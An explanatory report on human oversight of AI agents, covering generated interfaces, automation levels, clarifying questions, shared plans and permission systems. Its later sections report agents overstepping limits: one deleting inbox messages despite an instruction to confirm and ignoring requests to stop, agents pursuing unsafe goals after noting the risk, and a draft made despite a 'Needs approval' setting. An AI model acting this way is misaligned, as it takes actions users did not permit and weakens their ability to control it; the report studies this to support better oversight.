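| Code that runs | New code from the model | The app's own code | An outside developer's code, in a sandbox |
| Wait | Often a minute or two in Google's system | Time to write a component list, which can appear in stages | Time to call the tool and load an existing page |
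| Consistency | Controls and layout can both change | Controls look the same but can move | The same screen each time, but each company's looks different |

A model could generate a whole page explaining why fares rise before holidays, since the traveller can't lose money by clicking on it. The fare alert suits a catalogue, and the traveller still needs the airline's own map to choose a seat.

The methods also work together. An A2UI screen can contain an MCP App, and an MCP App can display an A2UI form.

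Google offers whole generated pages in its own products. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the Gemini app had an option called Dynamic view, which used Gemini 3 to write a custom interface, and that AI Mode in Google Search had interactive tools.

A2UI has official renderers for websites and for Apple and Android apps. Its users include Opal, Google's tool for building small AI apps without code, and CopilotKit, a toolkit for adding agents to software. Products may support different versions of A2UI. According to its list of adopters, Google's Agent Development Kit uses version 0.8, which the project now discourages. Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, has a built-in renderer, but Wang and Tian reported in May 2026 that it needed the data to be inside each component, not in a separate message. The last step of the fare alert, which changes one stored value, would therefore not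 have worked there as written.

MCP Apps has wider support among chat and coding products. Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix*, which volunteers maintain, lists support in Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, Cursor, Goose and Postman. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026) says OpenAI has made it the standard way for outside developers to build interactive features in ChatGPT. A screen appears only if both the product and the tool's server support the extension, so developers should also provide a text answer.

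### Screens for people and agents

The user of a screen may now be an agent. A computer-use agent booking the Chicago flight has to find and press the same buttons as the traveller would. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether established design advice works for both people and agents, starting with Nielsen's ten usability heuristics, a widely used set of general rules for interfaces.

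They concluded that five of the rules help agents as they stand: be consistent, make frequent work efficient, show options so that users don't have to remember them, prevent errors, and help users recover from them. The other five need adapting:

- **Show the system's status.** An agent that sees occasional screenshots may miss a message that disappears after two seconds or appears only when the mouse is over a button.
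- **Keep the design minimal.** Replacing words with icons can remove the text an agent needs to tell two controls apart.
- **Match the real world.** A person may guess that swiping turns a page, as in a book, but an agent may not.
- **Give users control and freedom.** An agent may not find a hidden shortcut for undoing a mistake, and having several ways to do a task can confuse it.
- **Provide help.** Searching through a manual adds steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong.

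The researchers proposed four additional rules: make important states visible in a screenshot, keep layouts and controls stable, give each step explicit controls for moving forward and back, and write instructions as procedures that an agent can follow. To test them, they built versions of a word processor with the same functions but different screens. In one pair, users had to drag an image to rotate it in the ordinary version, while the revised version had buttons for rotating and moving it.

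| Agent | Success with ordinary design | Success with all four rules | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 13% | 59% | 129 to 62 seconds |
| OpenCUA | 12% | 54% | 224 to 149 seconds |
| Agent-S3 | 21% | 61% | 280 to 140 seconds |

These are large gains from changing only the screen, but they probably overstate the benefit for everyday work. The researchers chose tasks that depended on the parts of the screen they had changed. The agents also used small models, and stronger ones may handle icons and dragging better. Even with all four rules, the agents failed about two tasks in five.

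The rule about stable layouts applies directly to generated screens. Following this rule alone raised success by 10 to 27 percentage points, depending on the agent. The experiment compared fixed designs, but a page that a model rewrites for every request could cause agents some of the same trouble it causes people who have learned where the buttons are.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the changes made the screens worse for people. Human judges compared six screenshots from each version and mostly rated the two as equal in appearance, ease of interaction, layout and overall usability. The judges didn't carry out any tasks, so the study can't show whether the revised screens would slow people down. The needs of agents and people are most likely to conflict over control, because an agent does better with one explicit route, while an experienced person may want several. A designer can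 keep keyboard shortcuts for experts and add visible buttons for agents and newcomers, but this makes the screen more crowded.

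## Deciding how much work to hand to the agent

A company that sets up an agent to pay its invoices can let it run the whole process, or limit it to reading the invoices and filling in a form. There are many levels of automation in between, and the best level can differ between parts of the same task.

### Four functions, each with its own level

Levels of automation began as a single scale. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank devised ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely. At the highest level, the machine decides and acts alone. At a lower level, it acts unless a person vetoes the action, and at a still lower level, it only offers options.

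A single scale can't easily describe an agent that reads every invoice by itself but never pays one. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different level. In the invoice task, they are:

- **Gathering information:** finding invoices in the company's email and copying out the supplier, amount and bank account.
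- **Analysing it:** comparing each invoice with the order and the delivery record, and looking for duplicates.
- **Deciding:** choosing whether to pay the invoice, hold it or question it.
- **Acting:** sending the payment.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a level of automation first by its effect on people's workload, awareness of what is happening, complacency and loss of skill. They consider the system's reliability and the consequences of a bad decision second, though a company with money at stake would want to consider them from the start.

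### Two ways to set up an invoice agent

A small building firm with 30 invoices a month, many from suppliers it will use only once, could reasonably choose different settings from a large retailer with 3,000, mostly for repeat orders.

| Function | Building firm | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Agent collects the invoices and copies out the details | Same |
| Analysing | Agent flags duplicates and odd amounts; bookkeeper checks that the work was done | Agent matches each invoice to an order and a delivery record |
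| Deciding | Bookkeeper decides on every invoice | Agent approves exact matches under $500 from known suppliers with unchanged bank details; bookkeeper decides on the rest |
| Acting | Agent prepares the payment; bookkeeper sends it | Agent schedules approved payments for the next day; bookkeeper can cancel them |

The building firm has few written orders to match against, and only its staff know whether the plumber came. With thirty decisions a month, the bookkeeper also has time to think about each one. At the retailer, a person approving 3,000 payments would probably stop reading them, so it makes more sense to have that person review only the exceptions.

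Both settings are vulnerable to errors in the details the agent gathers. The building firm's bookkeeper makes every decision, but can check a payment carefully and still be wrong to approve it if the agent has miscopied a bank account number or overlooked a credit note. Showing the original invoice beside the copied details would help the bookkeeper catch the wrong account number, but not the missing credit note, because nothing on the screen would show that it existed.

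### What more automation does to people

In 2014, a team that included one of the framework's authors combined 18 experiments on people working with automated systems in fields such as aviation and process control. Each compared at least two degrees of automation, which the team ranked from least to most automated. The team then calculated how closely each measure of people's results correlated with that ranking. A correlation of +1 would mean that the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

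| Measure | Experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it stopped working. The numbers measure how consistent each pattern was, not its size, so −0.34 does not mean people did 34% worse. The workload result is the least certain. Six experiments found that more automation reduced workload, two found that it increased workload, and four found no relationship.

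The trade-off looked steeper in the six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown. Still, the team sensibly suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation, which helps when they have to take over. It advised keeping people involved in some of the deciding and acting wherever a takeover would matter. The team found no middle level of automation that gave the benefits without the risk.

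For the retailer, this is a warning about what could happen when the agent is unavailable and staff must do the payment run by hand. It is a weaker guide to silent errors, because the automation in these experiments broke down completely, whereas an agent that pays the wrong supplier keeps running and reports success.

Also, most of the participants were students working on simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models like the four-function one may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to focus on the problems of real workplaces.

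### Autonomy levels for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) returns to a single scale, this time defined by the role left to the person.

| Level | Person's role | What this could mean for invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Bookkeeper runs the process and asks the agent for help with particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the invoices, and the bookkeeper can take over the agent's share at any time |
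| 3 | Consultant | Agent leads and asks for advice, such as which suppliers to pay first |
| 4 | Approver | Agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval |
| 5 | Observer | Bookkeeper can read the log and press an emergency stop |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is easy to miss. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 3, it might ask what the reader needs from the report. At level 4, it picks a format and asks the person to confirm it. The second question is quicker to answer, but it is also easy to agree without much thought, and the researchers list this rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4.

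They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent consult people often, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. This is a useful argument against the habit of raising autonomy whenever a better model comes out.

The scale is less useful for specifying a product. The retailer's agent fits level 4 fairly well, but the building firm's agent is harder to place. It gathers everything unprompted, as a high-level agent would, yet the bookkeeper makes every decision, which sounds like a low level. The level also doesn't determine how risky an agent is. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs one easy approval before acting may be about as risky as one that needs none.

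Level numbers don't match across schemes. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) also has five levels, but numbers them from 0 to 4. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the Feng levels to help decide how strictly a company should govern each agent. A buyer who hears that a product is "level 4" should ask which actions it can take without a person's approval.

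### Comparing four oversight strategies

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites to compare four oversight strategies. (This is a different team from the Chen and Zhang who compared generated interfaces with chat.) The strategies differed in delegation structure, or how person and agent divide the work, and engagement level, or how closely the person is involved.

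With plan-based strategies, agents took problematic actions less often, but people did not improve as much or as reliably at stopping or correcting those actions once they were visible.

An agent that adds travel insurance to a booking illustrates one possible explanation. A plan that rules out extras can prevent this, but if the agent adds the insurance anyway, the plan is little help, and the traveller has to notice a line on the checkout page and realise that it matters. The participants' comments fit this explanation. Whether they intervened depended partly on their controls and partly on whether they could recognise when a risky moment called for their judgement.

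No strategy was best on every rating participants gave, and trust differed most clearly between situations. Chen and colleagues conclude that maximising human involvement is not enough. So at the building firm, having the bookkeeper approve every payment will do little to stop fraud if a supplier's new bank account looks like any other line on the screen. Agreeing on a plan first is worthwhile because it prevents some errors, but the interface still has to make the remaining ones stand out.

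### What people choose to delegate

When people can choose how much work to hand to an AI system, they often choose to use it and check the result. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly computer science students in Milan, to judge an AI system's answers to questions about short videos, such as what a person did after holding a blanket. After each answer, participants said how they would use the system for a similar task in future. In 392 trials, they chose to use it and verify the result 230 times, to reject its help 114 times and to delegate fully 48 times.

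Trust mattered a great deal, but in 79% of the 217 trials where participants gave one of the top two trust ratings, they still chose to verify or reject. They also became somewhat more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust showed no such trend. Participants were only stating their intentions, and choosing to verify took no effort because they never had to do it, so the count of 230 probably overstates how often people would check in a working day.

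In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had twenty computer science undergraduates delegate real actions to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send email and change files. The students used it for five tasks on a study computer and rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
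| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check for missing parts | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. The researchers had designed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, but it caused no such reaction, probably because the agent only gave an answer that the student could check before submitting. The researchers suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't have this effect. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so the study doesn't show which property mattered most.

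Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning unhappiness that the agent acted without further permission, even if it did the job well. It differs from overreach, which is an action beyond what the person asked for. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review, in case there was something to add or leave out. An agent can therefore cause regret even when it follows instructions exactly. The researchers say the dissatisfaction was not about quality, but that seems too strong, since the email task also had the lowest success rating of the five.

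Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also did not want an agent to handle financial transactions, because they feared it would overspend, but they were glad to have it find a setting or do the typing.

People delegate differently as they gain experience. Anthropic studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2026. The Decoder reported that new users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, that figure passed 40% among people with 750 sessions, who also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to review fewer actions in advance and instead step in when something looks wrong. But part of the difference may arise because people who dislike delegating stop using the agent early, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how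 many errors people missed.

### How reliable agents are now

Checking everything was easier to justify a year or two ago. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people set agents computer tasks of their own, and the best agents, which used 2025 models, completed about 52% correctly. In *CURA*, published in August 2026, a computer-use agent fully solved 84.5% of its test tasks with help from a monitor that called a leading AI model when a run seemed to be going wrong. That help rescued 23 of 70 failed runs. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap between 52% and 84.5% is only a rough sign of progress.

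Tasks are also getting longer. The software vendor Future AGI cites a figure of about 318 tool calls per task for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer work, compared with roughly 30 on the original version. If each call had a 99.9% chance of being right and no error could be repaired, an agent would finish 97% of 30-call tasks but only 73% of 318-call tasks. Real agents repair some of their errors, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but it shows why a good record on short tasks may not carry over to long ones.

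The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but the best of these agents still falls short of a professional standard on more than half of the projects.

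None of these scores measures how well an agent will do on the retailer's own invoices, where small differences in the error rate matter a lot. Suppose the agent pays 2,400 invoices a month by itself, gets 1% of them wrong, and loses $200 on each error, or $4,800 in total. If a bookkeeper spends a minute checking each invoice and catches half of the errors, 40 hours of work save $2,400, or $60 an hour, which may be worth paying for. With an error rate of 0.1%, the same work saves $6 an hour.

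A short trial can't distinguish these two cases. An agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong has about a one in twenty chance of processing 300 without an error. The retailer would need about 3,000 invoices without an error to be similarly confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

### A procedure for dividing the work

1. **Split the task.** List what the agent would gather, analyse, decide and do. Treat different actions separately, since reading an inbox, emailing a supplier and paying one carry different risks.
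2. **Consider the stakes.** For each action, work out what a plausible mistake would cost and who would bear the cost. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that low-risk steps may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact ones generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval.
3. **Ask whether someone can undo it.** If nobody can, or if people outside the company will see it, have a person confirm the action first. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards is insufficient when they leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A delay, such as the retailer's next-day payments, can make an action reversible for a while. While one action waits for an answer, let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on it.
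4. **Name the evidence that would reveal a mistake.** A check that is easy to run may miss the error that matters. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers worked on code with a planted defect, and one said of the available checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". If nobody can say what a wrong result would look like, leave the decision with someone who knows the work.
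5. **Measure reliability on the company's own cases.** Run the agent on past invoices, including awkward ones, and then let it propose decisions on new ones without carrying them out. Count its errors by type, because one payment to a fraudster can cost more than a hundred late ones.
6. **Automate gathering and analysis first.** Hand over decisions and actions only for the kinds of case where the agent has done well, and set a limit on the amount at risk. Test again when the model or the process changes. If staff might have to take over, have them do some of the work by hand regularly.

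## Stating the goal and agreeing on a plan

After deciding which parts of a task the agent will do, a designer has to give people a way to say what they want. Even a detailed request, such as "Book a non-stop flight to Chicago next weekend for under $300, landing before 5 p.m.", leaves open whether the $300 includes a bag and what to do if the only flight under $300 lands at 5:20. The traveller may have no view on the later landing until that flight turns up.

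### Why requests leave so much out

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "gulf of envisioning" for the gap between what a person first has in mind and a request that would get a good result from a language model. Its example is a toast for a friend's retirement. The prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" will produce a toast, but to get a good one, the person has to work out that it should last about five minutes, be warm but funny, and mention golf.

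They divide the gulf into three gaps. People may not know how to frame a task so that the model can do it (the capability gap). A writer cutting two pages to one, for example, makes many choices about what to keep without listing them. People may not know which words will work, since small changes in wording can alter the output a lot (the instruction gap). They may also have no clear idea of what the result should be like, which leaves them little to judge it against (the intentionality gap). Someone who receives a finished toast has to judge it without having thought through which stories to leave out and why.

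Seeing a result helps people find out what they want. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that people's idea of a correct answer often changed while the agent was working. But Subramonyam and colleagues cite research in which people fixated on early examples and explored fewer alternatives. A person who receives a sentimental draft of a toast may keep polishing it and never consider a funny one, so a product could offer two or three different drafts. Their paper draws on earlier research and a review of existing tools, and doesn't measure how well such remedies work.

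### Forms, requirement lists and standing preferences

A form reminds people of details they would forget to write down. An empty baggage field, for example, prompts them to mention a bag before the agent starts searching. A slider suits preferences that people find hard to put into words, such as how much more they would pay to land an hour earlier. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) presents direct manipulation as an alternative to writing prompts. But a form has fields only for the details that its designer, or the model that generated it, anticipated.

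The agent can also restate the request as a list of requirements that separates what the person said from what the agent assumed. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who asked about ticket prices at the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the participant didn't live in Washington State. Few people would think to mention where they live, but anyone could correct the line "Assumed: not a Washington resident". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display of requirements and assumptions for checking finished answers. Showing a similar list before the agent starts work could prevent some mistakes.

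Saved preferences spare people from repeating themselves. ChatGPT's custom instructions, for instance, let people describe themselves and how they want answers written. But people have to predict what will matter later, and they can forget what they wrote. A traveller who saved a preference for the cheapest flight may not want it applied if that means a 6 a.m. departure for an elderly parent. The interface should therefore show which saved preferences it has applied to the current task.

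### When the agent should ask

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a way to decide when software should act without being told. Its test system, LookOut, read each email a person opened and estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked the person, or drafted an appointment.

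Acting brings a benefit if the person wants the appointment and does some harm, such as a distraction, if they don't. If *p* is the probability that they want it, LookOut should act when *p* × benefit is greater than (1 − *p*) × harm, which is when *p* is greater than harm ÷ (harm + benefit). If an unwanted appointment does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, LookOut should act only when it is more than 75% sure that the person wants it.

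By the same reasoning, an agent should ask a question when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm of interrupting. Suppose an agent planning a trip isn't sure which weekend the traveller means. A wrong guess would take 20 minutes to fix, and a question would take one minute of the traveller's time. With a 10% chance of error, guessing loses two minutes on average, so the agent should ask. With a 2% chance, it loses 24 seconds, so the agent should carry on without asking. The break-even point is 5%. But if a wrong guess would also waste a $280 ticket, even a 2% chance adds an average loss of $5.60, which probably justifies the question.

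This rule assumes that the answer will settle the matter and that the agent can estimate its chance of being wrong. An agent that is confidently mistaken won't ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied a version of the calculation to language-model agents in four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. Their version did at least as well as the best methods tuned by hand for each setting.

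Agents that don't make this calculation tend to handle unclear requests badly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models often settled on one reading of such a request. When told to ask, they either asked every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents invented missing details. Training can help. An agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests, and correctly judged whether a question was needed for 84% of all requests.

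An agent that asks more questions doesn't always produce better work. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and let agents ask for them. On a set of coding tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 percentage points to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79%. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which also studied software tasks, warns that extra questions can waste people's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant information.

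The timing of a clarification also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents correct clarifications at different points in a task. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent had done 10% of the work, but clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway through. An agent booking a trip should therefore ask which weekend the user means at the start, but it can ask for a frequent-flyer number later.

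Sometimes the agent can avoid both asking and guessing. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar for the whole week. A flight agent could similarly show fares for both weekends.

### Shared planning in Magentic-UI

Microsoft's Magentic-UI combines questions with a plan that people can edit:

1. The person types a task. If it is unclear, the lead agent, called the Orchestrator, asks a question.
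2. The Orchestrator writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language and assigns each step to a specialised agent. To make a spreadsheet of recent research papers, for example, one agent searches the web and another writes the file.
3. The person edits the steps, asks for changes in the chat, or requests a new plan. The agents start only when the person accepts one.
4. During the work, the Orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is finished and whether the plan still makes sense. If not, it drafts a new plan for the person to approve.
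5. Afterwards, the person can save the plan and reuse it for similar tasks.

A plan can be worth editing even when the request is clear. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the person knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official one.

The researchers tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. It answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with a simulated user. The simulated user was a language model that had a human-written plan for solving each question, so the gain reflects well-informed help rather than the help a typical person would give. In 18% of tasks the system also relied on the simulated user for the final answer, so better planning may explain only part of the gain.

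Twelve people then tried Magentic-UI. They often edited plans, usually to add personal preferences, and five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague. One suggested asking "what's your budget and maybe like are you vegan" for restaurant recommendations. Two preferred to get several questions at once. Three were disappointed when the agent failed to follow their changes to the plan.

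### Planning and working in turns with Cocoa

People can't foresee everything that will matter, so a plan agreed at the start may need to change. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers revise a plan as results come in. A researcher highlights a question in a project document, and the agent proposes several plans. After choosing one, the researcher can rewrite, add or delete steps, and assign each step to the agent or to themselves. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them.

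The researcher can then run the whole plan at once or one step at a time. Suppose the first step finds 13 papers. The researcher can open the list, remove two irrelevant ones, add one the agent missed, and let the next step use the corrected list. Cocoa stops at any step assigned to the researcher. It puts the final result below the plan in the document.

Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat window that used the same underlying agent. They gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, against 3 for chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ reliably. The researchers edited about a third of the steps they completed (28 of 86). The study didn't score the accuracy of the finished work, so it doesn't show whether Cocoa helped them get better answers.

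Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the lab they had given most steps to the agent, partly out of curiosity, but during the week they kept more for themselves, especially steps that involved close reading or the main idea of a project. One participant couldn't tell whether Cocoa was using information from their other plans. Cocoa was using that information but didn't show that it was.

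### Does planning together lead to well-placed trust?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether helping to write a plan teaches people when to rely on it, in a study of 248 people with six simulated everyday tasks. Half the participants could edit the agent's plan, and the rest had to accept it as written. Within each half, some people approved or corrected each action, while others let the agent run.

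The researchers counted trust as well placed if a participant trusted a plan with top marks or distrusted one with lower marks. The average score was about 0.50 in every group. Most people trusted the flawed plans, which were neatly organised and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I do not find any space for improvement."

This measure is imperfect because it depends on the plan's marks, not on the outcome. The plan for paying a credit card had a flaw, yet the agent completed the payment correctly in 78% of runs without human involvement. Anyone who trusted that plan still counted as wrong. He and colleagues also compared people's trust with the actual outcomes. Those scores were 0.64 to 0.66 in all four groups, so taking part didn't improve them either.

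Editing improved one bad plan a little and made good plans worse. The table compares the groups in which the agent ran without step-by-step approval.

| Task | Plan's marks out of 5, before and after editing | Correct outcomes, without and with editing |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 to 2.3 | 0% and 10% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 to 2.9 | 78% and 66% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 to 2.7 | 44% and 36% |
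| Set alarms | 5.0 to 4.3 | 95% and 75% |
| Book flights | 5.0 to 4.6 | 98% and 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 to 4.7 | 6% and 3% |

The differences in outcomes were statistically reliable only for currency and alarms. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so one transaction never happened. To fix the plan, people had to remember an unfamiliar formatting rule. A clearer editor might therefore harm outcomes less. Planning also took more mental effort and left people less confident in the plan.

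The result for trust fits the earlier comparison of oversight strategies, in which plans did more to prevent problematic actions than to help people stop them.

### Why a sensible plan can end in a wrong result

A plan is made before the agent has seen most of the pages and data it will use. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could check each action, the success rate rose from 6% to only 23%.

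Across the experiment, 235 of 717 runs with a top-rated plan produced a wrong result. In about half of these failures, the agent filled in a wrong detail, and in nearly all the others it failed to produce a valid action. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. Current models should fail less often, but a good plan still can't guarantee that the agent will enter details such as dates correctly.

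A plan can expose more of these errors if it includes the details the agent intends to use. A traveller can spot the wrong weekend in "Search for flights on Saturday 12 December" but not in "Search for suitable flights". If the agent will learn some details only during the work, the plan can include a point where the agent stops and shows what it has found, such as before choosing an itinerary.

### When the goal itself is the problem

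Agents may also pursue goals they should question. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) call this blind goal-directedness, a tendency of computer-use agents to pursue a goal even when it is infeasible, unsafe or wrong for the context. Unlike overreach, it can occur when the agent is doing exactly what the person asked. The researchers tested agents based on nine models on 90 tasks, divided into three groups.

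| Problem with the task | Example | Showed the tendency | Completed the unwanted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm visible only in context | Post the text of a file that turns out to contain a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Missing or ambiguous details | Run "the script" that tidies a folder containing two scripts | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goal | Protect private files by giving everyone full access | 87.4% | 28.9% |
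| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Model averages ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so these figures don't measure everyday error rates. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current rates may differ.

Telling the agents to consider safety and feasibility reduced the average to 65.2%. Also telling them to pause and reflect before each step reduced it to 61.4%. The effect varied widely, and Claude Opus 4 fell to 21.1% with the second instruction.

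Agents sometimes noticed a problem but went ahead. In the file-permissions task, an agent using the model o4-mini wrote that full access was insecure and recommended a safer setting, then typed the command for full access anyway. The person may never read a warning that appears only in the trace, so the interface should pause and offer the safer setting before the command runs.

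## Granting permission for the agent's actions

A pause before a risky command protects people only if the agent can't skip it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and nothing outside the model enforced it. A permission system adds that enforcement. It checks each action before it reaches the agent's tools and decides whether it may run.

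### Four designs

The bookkeeper at the building firm could control the invoice agent in four ways:

- **Asking about each action.** Before the agent emails a supplier or prepares a payment, an approval prompt asks the bookkeeper to allow or refuse that one action.
- **Standing rules.** The bookkeeper decides in advance. For example, the agent may always read invoices, must ask before it emails a supplier, and may never change a supplier's bank details.
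- **Automated action review.** A second model decides, in the bookkeeper's place, whether each proposed action may run.
- **A restricted workspace.** The agent works in a sandbox that holds copies of the invoices and has no connection to the bank. It can read, sort and draft without asking, because nothing it does there can move money.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let people set their own permissions for agents. Twelve spare people most of the work of writing rules, for instance by accepting ordinary language or predicting what someone would allow. Eleven state the rules precisely enough for formal analysis, and twelve enforce them without leaving the decision to a model. No system does all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

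The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. People mostly had to choose between frequent permission prompts and a reviewing model they could barely inspect or control. Some settings were also misleading. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the permission was set to "Needs approval". Claude Cowork kept its access to a folder whenever someone reopened an old session, and the researchers found no way to withdraw that access inside the app. The companies may have fixed these faults since, but anyone choosing a product can still check whether it lists the permissions it holds and lets people revoke them.

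### Why people stop reading prompts

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many approval prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so respondents were probably less careful than they reported.

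Practitioners check requests more closely when they look risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, while 61.7% would never give the agent sensitive data. This approach is sensible, but it fails when a harmful action looks ordinary, such as an email to a known supplier with the wrong file attached.

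Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and contrasts this with plans, which they reject 39% of the time. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless and people should approve them. The contrast shows that people will say no when they have something to judge, though rejecting a plan often just means asking for a change.

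Many users avoid permission prompts by approving commands in advance or turning the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of those working from the command line had written a standing rule that allowed some commands. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Without automated review, these users' agents would usually act with no review.

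### People against automated review

Anthropic compared the two directly in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

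The testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated action review, which it calls auto mode, blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. The published figures also show how often the two agreed:

| | Review blocked the command | Review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

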